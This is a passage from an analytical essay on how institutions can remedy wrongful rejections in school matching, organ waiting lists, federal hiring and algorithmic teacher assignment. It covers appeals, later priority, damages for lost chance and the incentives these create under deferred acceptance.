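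Trades can also create justified envy. For example, students 1 and 2 might swap places so that student 2 gets into North, even though student 3 wants to go there and has higher priority than student 2. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that families may list a popular school they don't want if they know they can trade the place later.

### Waiting before the offer is final

An employer with one job can't hold it back without leaving the work undone, but it can wait a few days before making the offer. Similarly, public bodies that buy goods and services often have to observe a standstill period after choosing the winning bidder, so that a losing bidder can challenge the choice before the contract is signed.

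Suppose C is a job and the clerk has recorded Cleo's 70 as 50. The employer tells the applicants their recorded scores and says it expects to appoint someone else unless it hears of a mistake within a week. Cleo sees the 50 and sends in her certificate. The employer corrects the score and offers her the job. Dan was next in line for a few days but had not received an offer.

A standstill needs no spare places, so it works as well for 150 wronged applicants as for one. It would have worked for the errors that were too large for any reserve to cover. Deferred acceptance already keeps every offer provisional until the algorithm stops, and a standstill in effect keeps offers provisional for a few more days so that people can check the result.

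Everyone has to wait, though, including the successful applicants, and Dan may take another job in the meantime even if he was the right choice. An employer can shorten the wait by sending the reasons with the rejection. Colorado's failed 2025 bill would have allowed 30 days to send them, and the rules adopted in 2026 allow 45 days to complete a review. A one-week standstill doesn't help an applicant who gets the reasons in the fourth week. The standstill also has to continue while the employer considers a complaint, at least for the place in dispute, or the employer could delay its answer until the standstill ends.

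A short standstill mainly catches mistakes that applicants can see in their own files. Some other errors take too long to find. Ireland's education department discovered the main fault in its grading model 19 days after the first university offers, and holding all the offers until then would have disrupted the start of the academic year. In Boston, some applicants learned of the grading error only after the school year had begun.

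For those mistakes, a school district can pause even earlier and show pupils their recorded scores and priorities before it runs the match. Ana would see the 65 and have it changed to 90, so the first round would place her correctly without anyone having to move. The check would not catch the 95 in Dan's file, because only he would see it.

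## Priority next time, or money

Suppose places A, B and C are training posts that open every year, and nobody notices until the following spring that the clerk entered Cleo's 70 as 50. Dan has had C all year, there is no money for another trainee there, and nobody kept a place in reserve. The institution can still give Cleo an advantage in the next round of applications, or pay her.

Later priority means an advantage in a future allocation that makes up for a past error. It works only if the allocation repeats, the applicant can wait for the next one, and somebody can measure how much the applicant lost through the error. Dan keeps his post, but a future applicant loses one. Suppose Eve, Finn and Gus apply the next year with scores of 95, 85 and 75, and Cleo applies again with her 70, which would ordinarily put her fourth. If C puts her first in its order, Eve gets A, Finn gets B, Cleo gets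 C and Gus gets nothing, although he outscored her and had no part in the mistake.

Institutions may find later priority easier than displacement because Gus has no offer to lose and may never learn why he missed out. But Dan gained from the error and Gus did not, so later priority isn't obviously fairer to the person who loses out. The advantage also has to be the right size. If all three places put Cleo first, she gets A, which is better than the post she lost, and Eve and Finn each move down one.

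### Waiting time for a kidney

American hospitals put patients who need a kidney on a waiting list, where they gain priority over time. According to Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, an adult's waiting time starts when the patient begins regular dialysis or, if earlier, on the first day the patient is on the list with a kidney function of 20 millilitres a minute or less.

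Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. From 1999, a common formula adjusted the estimate for Black patients. According to HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, race-based formulas gave Black patients results about 16 to 18 per cent higher than other patients with the same blood test. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 therefore got about 21, which was too high to start their waiting time for a transplant. Their function had to fall to about 17 before the formula gave the required 20.

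In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national system, banned race-based formulas for listing patients. From January 2023, it gave hospitals a year to search their lists for Black patients who should have qualified earlier. A hospital could prove the lost time with an old laboratory report that gave both a Black and a non-Black result, or by recalculating an old result without race. The scheme proposed in OPTN (2022) set no limit on the time a patient could recover.

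In the first six months, hospitals completed 6,103 corrections. Howell reports a median gain of 1.7 years and a maximum of 16.4. By June 2025, 21,119 patients had recovered 51,061 years of waiting time, according to HealthDay. That is an average of about 2.4 years each. *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that 7,484 of these patients received a kidney during the study that produced the figures. Many of them would eventually have received one without the credit.

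A waiting-time credit can fully correct the error if it comes early enough. Suppose patients at one hospital usually get a kidney after five years, and one patient's waiting time was counted from January 2020 instead of January 2018. If the hospital restores the two years in 2021, the patient reaches the front in January 2023, on time. If it restores them in July 2023, the patient goes straight to the front but has lost six months. The Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance (2023) noted that some patients did jump to the top of the list, which significantly affected transplant centres' operations.

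### Who paid for the credits

The study, led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi, compared transplant rates before and after the policy. The rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and then levelled off, while the rate for other patients did not change significantly. L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, said this suggested that the policy had not harmed patients of other races.

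But when a patient moves up the list because of a credit, the kidney they receive would otherwise have gone to someone else. This loss was hard to see partly because the number of transplants was growing. Howell counts 24,435 in the year before the July 2022 ban and 26,835 in the year after it. Black patients' share rose from 28.5 to 29.5 per cent. If it had stayed the same, they would have received about 265 fewer kidneys in the second year and everyone else about 265 more, an increase of 1.4 per cent. This is only a rough guide to the loss the credits caused, because they began partway through the second year and the share may have risen for other reasons. Still, a loss of that size is much easier to accept when thousands of people share it than when Gus bears all of it.

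Some of those who lost places in the queue were Black patients whom the formula had also harmed. According to an OPTN leaflet (2024), a patient's waiting time can only stay the same or increase, but a patient can still move down the queue when other patients' waiting times increase. A patient who lost two years but can't prove it falls behind those who recovered theirs.

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received a credit. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some had not learned of their disease until their kidneys failed, and that some hospitals may have had more resources than others to search old records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* covers 274 Black patients at one transplant centre. The centre credited 109 of them but could not find the necessary laboratory results for 104. Of the rest, 26 had already had a transplant, 26 were no longer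 on the list and nine had died.

The credits also don't help people who never reached the list, because they have no record to which a hospital can add waiting time. The same formulas delayed referrals to kidney specialists, as Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* points out.

### Priority consideration in federal hiring

A kidney waiting list keeps its order from one transplant to the next, but an employer usually makes a new list for each vacancy, so it needs a rule for carrying a correction forward. The *Delegated Examining Operations Handbook* (2019) from the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees hiring in the US government, has such a rule for candidates whom an agency ranked wrongly or left off the list it sent to the hiring manager.

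Suppose our four applicants want one federal job, and the manager may choose any of the top three, a traditional federal rule. With Cleo recorded as 50, the list is Ana, Ben and Dan, and the manager picks Dan. Cleo is entitled to a remedy because all four conditions are met: the manager chose from a faulty list, Cleo is in the top three on the corrected list, Dan is not, and Cleo is qualified for the job.

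If the manager had picked Ben, Cleo would get nothing, because Ben is within reach on either list. Yet she would have lost the same chance, since the manager could not have chosen her over Ben. The test identifies only people who lost out to someone who should not have been eligible, so it can miss others whom the error harmed.

The agency may offer Cleo an identical or equivalent job without a competition. If it doesn't, it must put her name at the top of the list for each suitable vacancy until she gets a job or has had as many considerations as she missed. Lists that the manager doesn't use don't count toward that number. The manager never has to hire her, so she regains only the chance of selection that she lost. Adding her to a list also means the manager can no longer choose the person who would have been third.

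Dan may also lose his job. If the agency finds the error before he starts work, it should pause the appointment, and withdraw the offer if it can't find a lawful way to hire him. If he has started, it must look for another lawful basis for employing him, such as an earlier vacancy for which he would have been within reach. If it finds none, it must remove him or ask OPM for an exception to spare him hardship. The DOI FIRES Program Office, an Interior Department office that handles firefighter recruitment, reserves priority consideration for cases where it can't correct the list itself (*Correcting Lost Consideration*, 2021).

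Candidates depend heavily on the agency to find the mistake. In 2025 OPM declined to require agencies to set up an ombudsman for complaints about how they apply the selection rules, pointing out that agencies already document and audit such decisions.

### The rightful place

A person who finally gets the job may still be worse off than if they had got it when they should have. Bowman Transportation, an American trucking company, had refused to hire Black applicants as long-distance drivers. A trial court ordered it to give them priority for future vacancies but refused to backdate their seniority (their rank by length of service). At Bowman, seniority decided who lost their job first in a layoff and who won the bidding for routes. The company paid drivers by the mile, so seniority also affected their wages.

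In *Franks v. Bowman Transportation Co.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that hiring alone "falls far short" of making a victim of hiring discrimination whole. Courts should normally also give victims the seniority they would have had if the company had hired them when they applied, which the opinion calls their "rightful place". A victim who applied to be a driver in 1970 and got the job in 1973 would rank above a driver hired in 1971, who would then be more likely to lose their job in a layoff.

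Bowman argued that this was unfair to its other drivers. The Court answered that when an employer shares out scarce benefits by seniority, any correction will affect other people's interests, and that if this were reason enough to refuse, the law could not repair the harm from discrimination. The Court described the result as sharing the burden. Existing drivers kept the seniority they had earned, including any who got their jobs only because of the discrimination, so many victims would still rank lower than they should have.

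Longer holidays and larger pensions cost the company money, but better protection from layoffs for some drivers leaves others more exposed to them. The Court did not decide whether an employer could be required to compensate the workers who lose protection in this way. Such payments would address part of the objection to later priority, because an institution could in principle give Cleo the next post and compensate Gus for losing it.

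The Court also made it easier for victims to prove their loss. Since the applicants had already shown a pattern of discrimination, Bowman had to prove that a particular person was not a victim, for example because it had no vacancy when they applied. By the time the Court heard the case, the trial court's order had led Bowman to hire only about five to seven of the 166 rejected Black applicants who had claimed the necessary qualifications, though litigation over others continued.

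Bowman had hired one of the applicants, Lee, eight months after first refusing him, and the trial court awarded Lee $6,124.58 in back pay for the delay. Back pay can cover the months a person has already lost, while seniority affects every later layoff and route assignment. But both remedies are for unlawful discrimination, so Cleo could not claim them for a typing error.

### Paying for a lost chance

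Money doesn't require a future vacancy, and it puts the burden on the institution that made the mistake, not on Dan or Gus. If Cleo would certainly have got the place, she can claim its value less the value of whatever she got instead. Often nobody can be certain she would have, because a manager would still have had to choose among several good candidates.

Damages for a lost chance equal the value of the place times the probability that the applicant would have got it. If an error took away a 30 per cent chance of a post worth 40,000, the award is 0.3 × 40,000 = 12,000. If the error only lowered the chance, the value is multiplied by the reduction. In the weighted lottery, the wrong score lowered Cleo's chance by about 5.5 percentage points, so she would get about 2,200 for a post worth 40,000.

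Civil courts more often apply the but-for test, which usually requires a chance above 50 per cent. An applicant with a 30 per cent chance then gets nothing, and one with a 60 per cent chance gets the full 40,000. Suppose an employer makes the same mistake in ten competitions, each time against someone with a 30 per cent chance. On average, three of the ten would have got their jobs, so the mistakes cost the applicants 120,000 in total, but under the but-for test the employer pays nothing. Paying each applicant 12,000 would equal their total loss, though about seven would receive money for jobs they would not have got, and about three would receive much less than they lost.

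One objection is that nobody can prove the 30 per cent. An employer can rerun its screening software to estimate an applicant's chance of an interview, but this doesn't show how the interview would have gone. If the employer interviewed ten people, one in ten is a reasonable starting point, though the applicant's qualifications may justify a higher or lower figure. The court could also require the employer to prove that the chance was small, as in the Bowman case. This is fairest when the employer has all the records, but applicants could be overpaid if an honest employer kept poor records.

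The 40,000 is also uncertain. Someone who misses out on a job usually finds another, and the law applied in the Bowman case deducts from back pay whatever the person earned in the meantime, or could have earned with reasonable effort. If the lost post paid 40,000 a year and the applicant earned 30,000 elsewhere, the post was worth 10,000 a year more to them, and a 30 per cent chance of one year in it was worth 3,000. Someone also has to decide how many years to count and what the job's prospects were worth.

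Critics may also object to paying many people for one place. Suppose ten equally good people apply for a job worth 40,000, and the software wrongly rejects eight of them before the interviews. If a court corrects each rejection separately, it compares that applicant only with the two people interviewed and finds a one-in-three chance. The eight awards of about 13,333 come to nearly 107,000, more than two and a half times the value of the job. If the court corrects all eight rejections together, each person had a one-in-ten chance and gets 4,000, or 32,000 in total. Calculated this way, the applicants' chances can't add up to more than 100 per cent, so the total award can't exceed the value of the place. A court that hears the claims years apart may struggle to do this calculation.

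### Italian teachers whom an algorithm passed over

Italian courts have awarded money to teachers when an algorithm gave a post to someone ranked below them. Italy's education ministry fills temporary teaching posts from provincial rankings. Teachers list the schools where they would work, and since 2022 a computer has assigned the posts in order of rank. It runs further rounds as more posts become free.

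The dispute is about what happens when none of a teacher's chosen schools has a post in the first round. Suppose our four applicants are teachers, ranked Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, and Ana lists only school A. In September only B and C need teachers, so Ben and Cleo get those posts. In October a post opens at A. The ministry's system treated someone in Ana's position as having given up every post for the year, so it would have continued down the ranking and given A to Dan.

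A teacher in the province of Chieti lost out in this way in 2022–23. In her case, the Corte di Cassazione (2026), Italy's highest civil court, held that teachers give up only the schools they leave off their lists. It found the ministry's reading of the rule unreasonable and contrary to the principle of appointment on merit. The ministry had argued that its approach kept the process quick, but the court replied that a computer can easily find the highest-ranked teacher who wants a newly vacant post. Lower courts had disagreed about how to read the rule, and the ministry had already rewritten it in February 2026.

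The ruling settled how to read the rule, but not what the teacher should receive. By the time the trial court decided in her favour, the school year was over, so the court could not give her the post. It awarded damages based on the ranking points she would have earned by working that year. Service counts towards a teacher's position in later rankings, so restoring the points is a form of later priority, though it doesn't replace a year's pay. In the next ranking, it also moves her above some teachers who may have had nothing to do with the original assignment.

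In another case, the ministry argued that a teacher's claim could not proceed because she had not notified the other teachers whose interests it affected. She then limited the claim to damages and recognition of her right to the post, and the Tribunale di Roma (2023) held that the others therefore did not need to take part. A claim for the post itself could have made them her opponents. According to a commentary published by Astrid (2023), the court found that the algorithm had made a gross error and ordered the ministry to pay. The teachers' union Anief, which supported a similar claim in Ivrea, reports an award of more than 10,000 euros there.

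### A school year, a job and an organ

| What the applicant lost | Later priority | Money |
|---|---|---|
| A year at a preferred school | Useful if a seat opens in the child's own year group | Can pay for tutoring or travel, but the year has no market price |
| A job | Useful if the employer often fills similar posts | Can replace lost pay |
| A kidney | Useful if the patient survives and the lost time is on record | Can cover some costs but can't supply a kidney |

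Next year's entrants will be a year younger than Cleo, so priority over them is worthless to her unless she repeats a year. She needs a seat in her own grade, and may wait a long time for one to open. University students can more easily start a year late, which is why India's courts could order a medical seat in the following year. For a child, money can pay for a tutor or the bus to a more distant school, but it is hard to put a price on a year with different teachers and friends.

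An employer can combine the two remedies by paying Cleo for the months she lost and considering her first for the next similar job. This suits a large company that hires every month. At a small firm that appoints one manager every ten years, priority for the next opening is of little use, and money is the only practical remedy.

A kidney patient can often wait on dialysis, but a patient with liver failure has no comparable treatment. The MELD score ranks liver patients mainly by how ill they are now, so correcting a wrong score puts the patient back in the right position. Extra priority for past delay would put them ahead of someone sicker. If the patient has already died, money can only go to the family.

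## Whether appeals invite strategic behaviour

The remedies so far all start from the lists that applicants submitted, but a family that knows it can appeal may write a different list. Cerrone and colleagues quote advice from an English admissions forum to a parent who had asked how to rank some selective schools and a safer alternative. The advice was to rank the selective schools higher, so that the family could appeal a rejection.

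That advice does no harm if the family prefers the selective school, since an honest list would put it higher anyway. But some appeals may reward a dishonest list. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof when its result is final, but it may not be when an appeal can follow. Families who understand appeals would then gain, while those who don't would lose out. Errors would also be harder to correct, because institutions use the lists to work out the corrected match, and strategic lists would lead them to assign people places they don't want.

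### Leaving a school off the list

In the example with North, South and West, student 3 likes North best, but applying there starts the rejection chain that leaves student 3 at West. If student 3 lists only West, no chain starts, and student 1 gets South and student 2 gets North. Student 3 can then ask for North on the grounds that student 2 has lower priority there. If the district grants every claim of this kind, student 3 gets their first choice instead of their third.

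Kojima (2011), in *Robust stability in matching markets*, calls a procedure robustly stable if it is stable, strategy-proof and immune to this combination of a false list and a later claim. Kojima proves that such a procedure exists only if the priorities contain no cycle, and that in that case it is deferred acceptance. The example has a cycle, because North ranks student 1 above student 3 and student 3 above student 2, while South ranks student 2 above student 1. If every place ranks Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan in the same order, there is no cycle, and none of them can gain in this way.

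Even then, two applicants might gain by acting together. Afacan's *Group Robust Stability in Matching Markets* (2012) proves that no procedure is safe against every group, with or without cycles. Suppose all four prefer A to B and B to C, and Ana lists B first to help Cleo. Ben gets A, Ana gets B and Cleo gets C. Ana then claims Ben's place at A, and Cleo takes the place Ana leaves at B. Ana ends up where an honest list would have put her, Cleo does better, and Ben has no place unless the district hears his claim too.

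A district can defeat student 3's plan by following the chain to its end, because students 2 and 1 then make claims of their own and student 3 returns to West. That defence fails if the district adds a place at North, since nobody has to leave and no chain follows. A simpler rule that works in both cases is to hear appeals only about schools that the applicant listed above the one they got, as England and Northern Ireland do. Student 3 listed nothing above West and so has nothing to appeal. The rule also stops Ana, who listed B above A.

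### Parents who wanted to trade places

Swapping places seems safer than claiming one because both sides agree to it. In 2015 Amsterdam assigned secondary school places by deferred acceptance, with a separate lottery at each school. *School choice in Amsterdam goes to court over tie-breaking* (2015) quotes a newspaper article on how two disappointed children could sit next to each other in class, each with a place at the other's favourite school. OSVO, the city's association of secondary schools, did not allow such swaps.

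One father wanted a swap so that his daughter, who loved music and dance, could go to the Geert Groote school. He and 32 other parents brought a case against OSVO, asking for 2015 to count as a trial year and for the ban on trading to start the year after. OSVO (2015) had already called the parents' question understandable, but said that trading would ignore the schools' reserve lists and might let the strongest win. An independent committee did consider individual requests to review a result, under OSVO's *Verzoekprocedure Onafhankelijke Commissie Matching* (2015).

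By early July the court had refused to allow the trades. It reasoned that trading would harm pupils higher on the waiting lists, and that allowing it once would make the system unusable in later years. It also found that the rules had been clear. *Geen loting, maar aangepaste matching voor middelbare scholen in Amsterdam*, a position paper on reforming the match, conceded that the judge had understood the reason for the ban well.

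Four economists warned in *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015* (2015) that if families in later years could benefit from listing popular schools second, third and fourth just to have something to trade, officials could no longer tell parents that an honest list is best.

Suppose A, B and C are schools with one place each and separate lotteries. A's draw puts Ben first, then Ana, then Cleo, and B's draw puts Cleo ahead of Ben. Ana and Cleo both like A best, then C, then B. Ben likes B best, then A. With honest lists, Ana gets A, Ben gets B and Cleo gets C. If Cleo instead lists B second, she goes there after A rejects her and displaces Ben. Ben then goes to A and displaces Ana, who gets C. Cleo and Ben then swap, so Cleo gets A even though Ana beat her in A's draw. Cleo took a risk, because she wrote her list without knowing the draws. If she had found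 no one to swap with, she would have been stuck at B, which she likes less than C.

### Why nobody can improve on deferred acceptance for free

A district could build the trades into its algorithm, but the incentive problem would remain. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof procedure, stable or not, can give some students better places than deferred acceptance does without giving any student a worse one.

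Suppose a procedure never rewards students for misreporting their preferences, never gives anyone a worse place than deferred acceptance, and in some case gives Cleo school B instead of C, which she likes less. Now let Cleo list only B. Deferred acceptance must leave her without a place, or she would have gained by shortening her list. The new procedure must still give her B, or she would gain by handing in her full list. It therefore places Cleo and everyone whom deferred acceptance places, so some school has more students than under deferred acceptance. Under deferred acceptance, that school must have had an empty place that one of its new students wanted. Deferred acceptance never leaves such a place empty, so no such procedure can exist.

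The sacrifice varies by city. In New York, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues calculated that about 1,500 students, or 1.9 per cent, could have attended a school they preferred without harming anyone or violating the original priorities. About 4,300 more, or 5.5 per cent, could have gained if the city had overridden priorities. In Boston both numbers were negligible. The calculations use the lists families submitted under deferred acceptance, and families might submit different lists if the city tried to make these improvements.

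Amsterdam reduced the demand for trades instead of allowing them. From the following year it gave each pupil one lottery number for all schools. If schools have no other priorities, no two pupils will want to swap, because the one with the better number chose while the other's place was still free. In the economists' simulations, a single lottery raised the share of pupils who got their first choice from 73.6 to 82.0 per cent, but also raised the share who got a random place from 0.9 to 1.6 per cent.

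The city still uses a lottery of this kind. The University of Amsterdam's *How can algorithms allocate school places fairly* (2026) describes Tasnim's research on a method meant to give more pupils a place high on their lists. The method can improve results overall, but pupils can gain by changing their lists even if all they know is which schools are popular first choices.

### Adding an appeal to the match

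The proof that nobody can improve on deferred acceptance assumes a fixed number of places. It doesn't cover appeals that add places, because a school can then take more students even if it had no empty place. Cerrone and colleagues study such appeals, treating the match and the appeal as two stages of one procedure.

In the first stage, families submit ranked lists of schools, and either immediate or deferred acceptance assigns the places. In the second, each student may appeal for any school they ranked above the one they got. Appeals are free, and each successful appeal adds a place. A student who wins several appeals takes their favourite of those schools.

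Under what the paper calls strict appeals, a student wins if they have higher priority than someone the school admitted in the first stage. Deferred acceptance remains strategy-proof with these appeals because it leaves no justified envy according to the lists students submit. No strict appeal can therefore succeed, and the two stages together give the same result as the first alone.

Under probabilistic appeals, a student without such a claim also wins with some fixed probability p, independently at each school. In a survey by the same researchers, members of English appeal panels assessed similar cases quite differently, so the panels can be hard to predict. Honest lists remain best under deferred acceptance, because an honest student gets the best first-stage place available to them and can also appeal to every school they like better. If p is 10 per cent and there are two such schools,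 the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. Leaving one off the list would reduce that chance to 10 per cent.

Deferred acceptance becomes manipulable under a slightly looser standard, in which a student can also win an appeal by having the same priority as someone admitted, for example after losing a tie-break. Cerrone and colleagues give an example with four students and four schools with one place each, here called Hill, Park, Mill and Lake. Hill ranks Max first and Kim and Lou equal second, with the tie-break favouring Lou. Park's order is Lou, Kim, Max, Nia, and Mill's is Nia, Max, Lou.

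| Student | True preferences | Result if all are honest | Result if Kim leaves out Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | Hill, Park, Lake | Lake | Lake, then Hill on appeal |
| Lou | Mill, Hill, Park | Park | Hill |
| Max | Park, Mill, Hill | Hill | Park |
| Nia | Park, Mill | Mill | Mill |

Park rejects Nia, who takes Mill from Lou, and Lou takes Hill from Kim on the tie-break. If Kim's list is honest, she applies to Park and pushes out Max. Max takes Hill from Lou, who takes Park from Kim. Kim gets Lake and can't appeal for Hill, because Max outranks her there. If she leaves Park off her list, Max stays at Park and Lou stays at Hill, where Kim is level with Lou and so wins her appeal. As with student 3, she gains by not starting a chain that would bring in a rival who outranks her.

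### Immediate acceptance with appeals

Under immediate acceptance, applicants can gain by misreporting their preferences even without appeals, and appeals remove one of the main reasons to do so. Suppose Cleo likes B best, while Ana, Ben and Dan still prefer A to B and B to C. If everyone lists honestly, Ana gets A and Cleo gets B in the first round. Ben applies to B after it has filled, so he gets C. Without appeals, he would have done better to list B first. With strict appeals, he can list A first and then win an added place at B, because he outranks Cleo.

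Cerrone and colleagues prove that any student who can gain from a false list under immediate acceptance with strict appeals could also gain from one without appeals, but in some cases a student can gain only without appeals. If the false list gets the student into a school directly, the same list works without appeals. If the student gets in by appeal, the school must have admitted someone with lower priority. The higher-priority students who listed the school first therefore did not fill it, so the student could have got in without appeals by listing it first.

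Applicants can still gain from some false lists. In the example, Dan has no place, but if he lists C first, he gets it in the first round, and Ben wins B on appeal as before. This leaves Ana at A, Ben and Cleo at B, and Dan at C. Deferred acceptance would have put Cleo at C and left Dan out, so both of them are better off and nobody is worse off.

The paper's main theorem is that, for any preferences and strict priorities, there are lists such that no student can gain by changing only their own, and every student gets a school at least as good as under honest deferred acceptance. Ergin and Sönmez showed in 2006 that, without appeals, no such equilibrium of immediate acceptance gives any student a better school than honest deferred acceptance does.

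Cerrone and colleagues' proof uses a version of immediate acceptance in which a full school takes an extra applicant who outranks someone in its ordinary places. Suppose this version left some students worse off than deferred acceptance, and consider the one it placed earliest. Deferred acceptance gives this student a place at some school s, but the new version rejected them there, so everyone in the ordinary places at s ranks higher. Because the first student has one of the places at s under deferred acceptance, at least one of these higher-ranked students must be elsewhere. Deferred acceptance is stable, so that higher-ranked student must prefer their school to s. They are therefore also worse off under the new version, which contradicts the choice of the first student, because the new version placed them earlier. Appeals can reproduce the extra admissions. Students with ordinary places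 list their school first, while the others list schools honestly down to the one they will get and win a place there on appeal.

The theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but families might settle on a worse one. The comparison with deferred acceptance is also uneven, because appeals add places. If B had two places from the beginning, deferred acceptance would give the same result in the example, with Ben and Cleo at B and Dan at C.

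### The laboratory experiment

Cerrone and colleagues tested their predictions on 1,022 people in 59 sessions. In each of ten rounds, participants formed groups of seven and applied to three schools with two places each. They earned 15 points for their first choice, 10 for their second, 5 for their third and nothing without a place. They knew everyone's preferences and priorities but not one another's lists. They had to complete a short typing task to appeal. Probabilistic appeals without a valid claim succeeded one time in ten.

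| Procedure | Appeals | Honest lists | Average rank of final place | Stable results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance | None | 28% | 2.33 | 37% |
| Immediate acceptance | Strict | 39% | 2.06 | 71% |
| Immediate acceptance | Probabilistic | 39% | 2.04 | 60% |
| Deferred acceptance | None | 29% | 2.74 | 100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Strict | 32% | 2.74 | 100% |
| Deferred acceptance | Probabilistic | 33% | 2.61 | 65% |

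A rank of 1 means a first choice, and participants without a place count as rank 4. Stability in the last column is based on the lists that participants submitted.

Appeals raised honesty under immediate acceptance by about 11 percentage points. The evidence is firm for probabilistic appeals but weaker for strict appeals, where a cautious test that counts each session as one observation could not rule out chance (p = 0.122). Honesty was just as rare under deferred acceptance, where no false list can help, but about 92 per cent of false lists did not affect the participant's place. Under immediate acceptance almost two thirds of false lists did, and these hurt the participant more often than they helped.

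Strict appeals improved the average rank under immediate acceptance by 0.27. Of that, 0.16 came in the first stage, before any appeals were decided and while each group still had only six places. This gain came entirely from people writing different lists because they could appeal later. The remaining 0.11 came from successful appeals, which added places, so part of it reflects the larger supply rather than better use of the same places.

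Participants used their appeals badly, although they knew all the priorities. Under immediate acceptance with strict appeals, they filed only 166 of the 233 appeals that were certain to succeed and would have improved their place, but also filed 465 that could not succeed. Under deferred acceptance with strict appeals, no appeal can succeed, yet they filed 1,083 of a possible 1,845. Real families know much less about priorities and have to prepare a case, so they probably leave even more valid claims unused. When the researchers recalculated the results as if everyone had filed every worthwhile appeal, the share of stable results under immediate acceptance rose from 71 to 94 per cent.

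### Appeals against the score

Cerrone and colleagues assume that the priorities are correct, so in their model a strict appeal never succeeds under deferred acceptance. Real appeals do succeed there, because schools misapply their criteria and software gets scores wrong. The paper's proof that applicants can safely be honest depends on appeals having nothing to correct, so it doesn't cover an appeal against the score itself.

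If every school uses the same score, appeals give applicants no reason to misstate their preferences. Suppose a clerk has recorded Ben's score of 80 as 65, and a school will add a place for him on appeal if his true score beats that of someone it admitted. Applicants with higher recorded scores choose before Ben, so his list can't change where they go. He might need to appeal to the schools they have filled, but his chances there don't depend on his list. If he lists schools in his true order of preference, he gets the remaining place he likes most and can appeal to every full school he likes better.

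When schools rank applicants differently, the same rule can reward a false list. Suppose Kim's true priority at Hill is higher than Lou's, but a program has ranked her below him. Deferred acceptance then runs as it did when Lou beat her in the tie-break. If Kim lists her schools honestly, Max ends up at Hill and she has no claim. If she leaves out Park, Lou ends up at Hill, and Kim wins her appeal by showing that she should rank above him. Letting people appeal only for schools they listed doesn't prevent this, because Kim did list Hill. But few families could do this on purpose, because they would need to know a great deal about other students' lists.

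The but-for test closes this gap, because it gives Kim an added place only if a rerun with the right priorities and the same lists puts her somewhere better. In the rerun, with Park off her list, Kim at first keeps Hill when Lou applies there. Lou then goes to Park and pushes out Max, who takes Hill from Kim. Kim gets Lake, so her appeal fails.

Under the but-for test, a student can't gain by submitting a false preference list. The student gets the better of two results, one from deferred acceptance with the recorded priorities and the other from deferred acceptance with the correct ones. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof with any fixed priorities, so a false list can't improve either result, and therefore can't improve the better of the two. The test also makes a separate rule about listed schools unnecessary, because a rerun never places students at schools they left off their lists.

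This reasoning holds only if a pupil's list affects neither the error nor the chance that someone finds it. A program that marks pupils down for listing a school second would break that condition. So would a district that checks the files only of pupils who got no place, since a pupil who suspects an error might then list only one school to make sure a rejection leads to a check. The remedy must also be an added place, because if the institution takes places back, an applicant who has gained from an error may want to submit a list that keeps the wronged person from complaining.

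Limits on the length of lists, such as New York's, can also encourage strategic behaviour, because a family that has filled its list must choose between a safe school and an ambitious one that it could later appeal for. However, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that between 72 and 80 per cent of families in New York listed fewer schools than they could.

### Judgement and second tries

If the complaint is that a model predicted badly, a panel can't rerun the match. It has to use its judgement, and its decisions can look to families much like the probabilistic appeals in Cerrone and colleagues' experiment. Such appeals don't make preference lists less honest under deferred acceptance, but they do disturb its results. In the experiment, each group of seven had on average 0.31 cases of justified envy and 0.78 cases of someone wanting an empty place. A district can fill the empty places in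 a second round, but that doesn't reduce the envy.

When a language model rescores an application on appeal, the applicant can succeed by chance. Suppose an applicant's CV makes the shortlist in three runs out of ten, and the employer runs the program again whenever the applicant asks and keeps only the results that help. After three requests, the applicant has a 66 per cent chance of making the shortlist at least once (1 − 0.7³). Every rejected applicant near the cutoff then has a reason to ask, whether or not they suspect an error. An employer can remove that reason by deciding in advance how many runs to average and using the same number for everyone.

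In hiring, applicants seldom submit preference lists, so any strategic behaviour would mostly concern evidence. An applicant who can add a missing certificate during the review has less reason to check the application before sending it. A reviewer who applies the but-for test to what the applicant originally sent would correct the software's misreading of a certificate, but not the applicant's failure to attach one.

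## Whether the exclusion is principled

Colorado's failed 2025 bill would have refused Cleo an appeal because Dan already had the place. Someone defending that exclusion could argue as follows.

1. Once an institution has filled a place, it no longer has that place to give.
2. Taking the place back would wrong its holder, who relied on the offer and made no mistake.
3. A review that can't give the applicant the place can't change the result, so it is empty.
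4. A competition has many losers, and reviewing every case would cost too much.
5. The prospect of an appeal gives applicants reasons to misstate their preferences or to hold up other people's offers.

The conclusion is that someone who loses a competition should have no right to appeal. The argument can still hold if each premise has a few exceptions. If appeals seldom get anyone a place, even a modest burden may outweigh their benefit.

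But the 2025 bill would have let some rejected borrowers appeal over wrong data, even though banks also have to pay reviewers and borrowers can also mislead them. The claims about cost and behaviour therefore support excluding competitions only if appeals are less useful, more expensive or easier to abuse when places are scarce.

### Whether the place has gone

The school can't give Cleo C while Dan has it. But hiring software makes most of its rejections when it screens applications, before anyone has the job. In the August draft of the rules for Colorado's 2026 act, the employer that interviews 10 of 87 applicants has rejected 77 people while the job is still open (Colorado Attorney General, 2026).

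An employer that can interview ten people can nearly always interview one more. This weakens a reply that defenders of the exclusion could make, which is that interviews are scarce places too and ten other people now have them.

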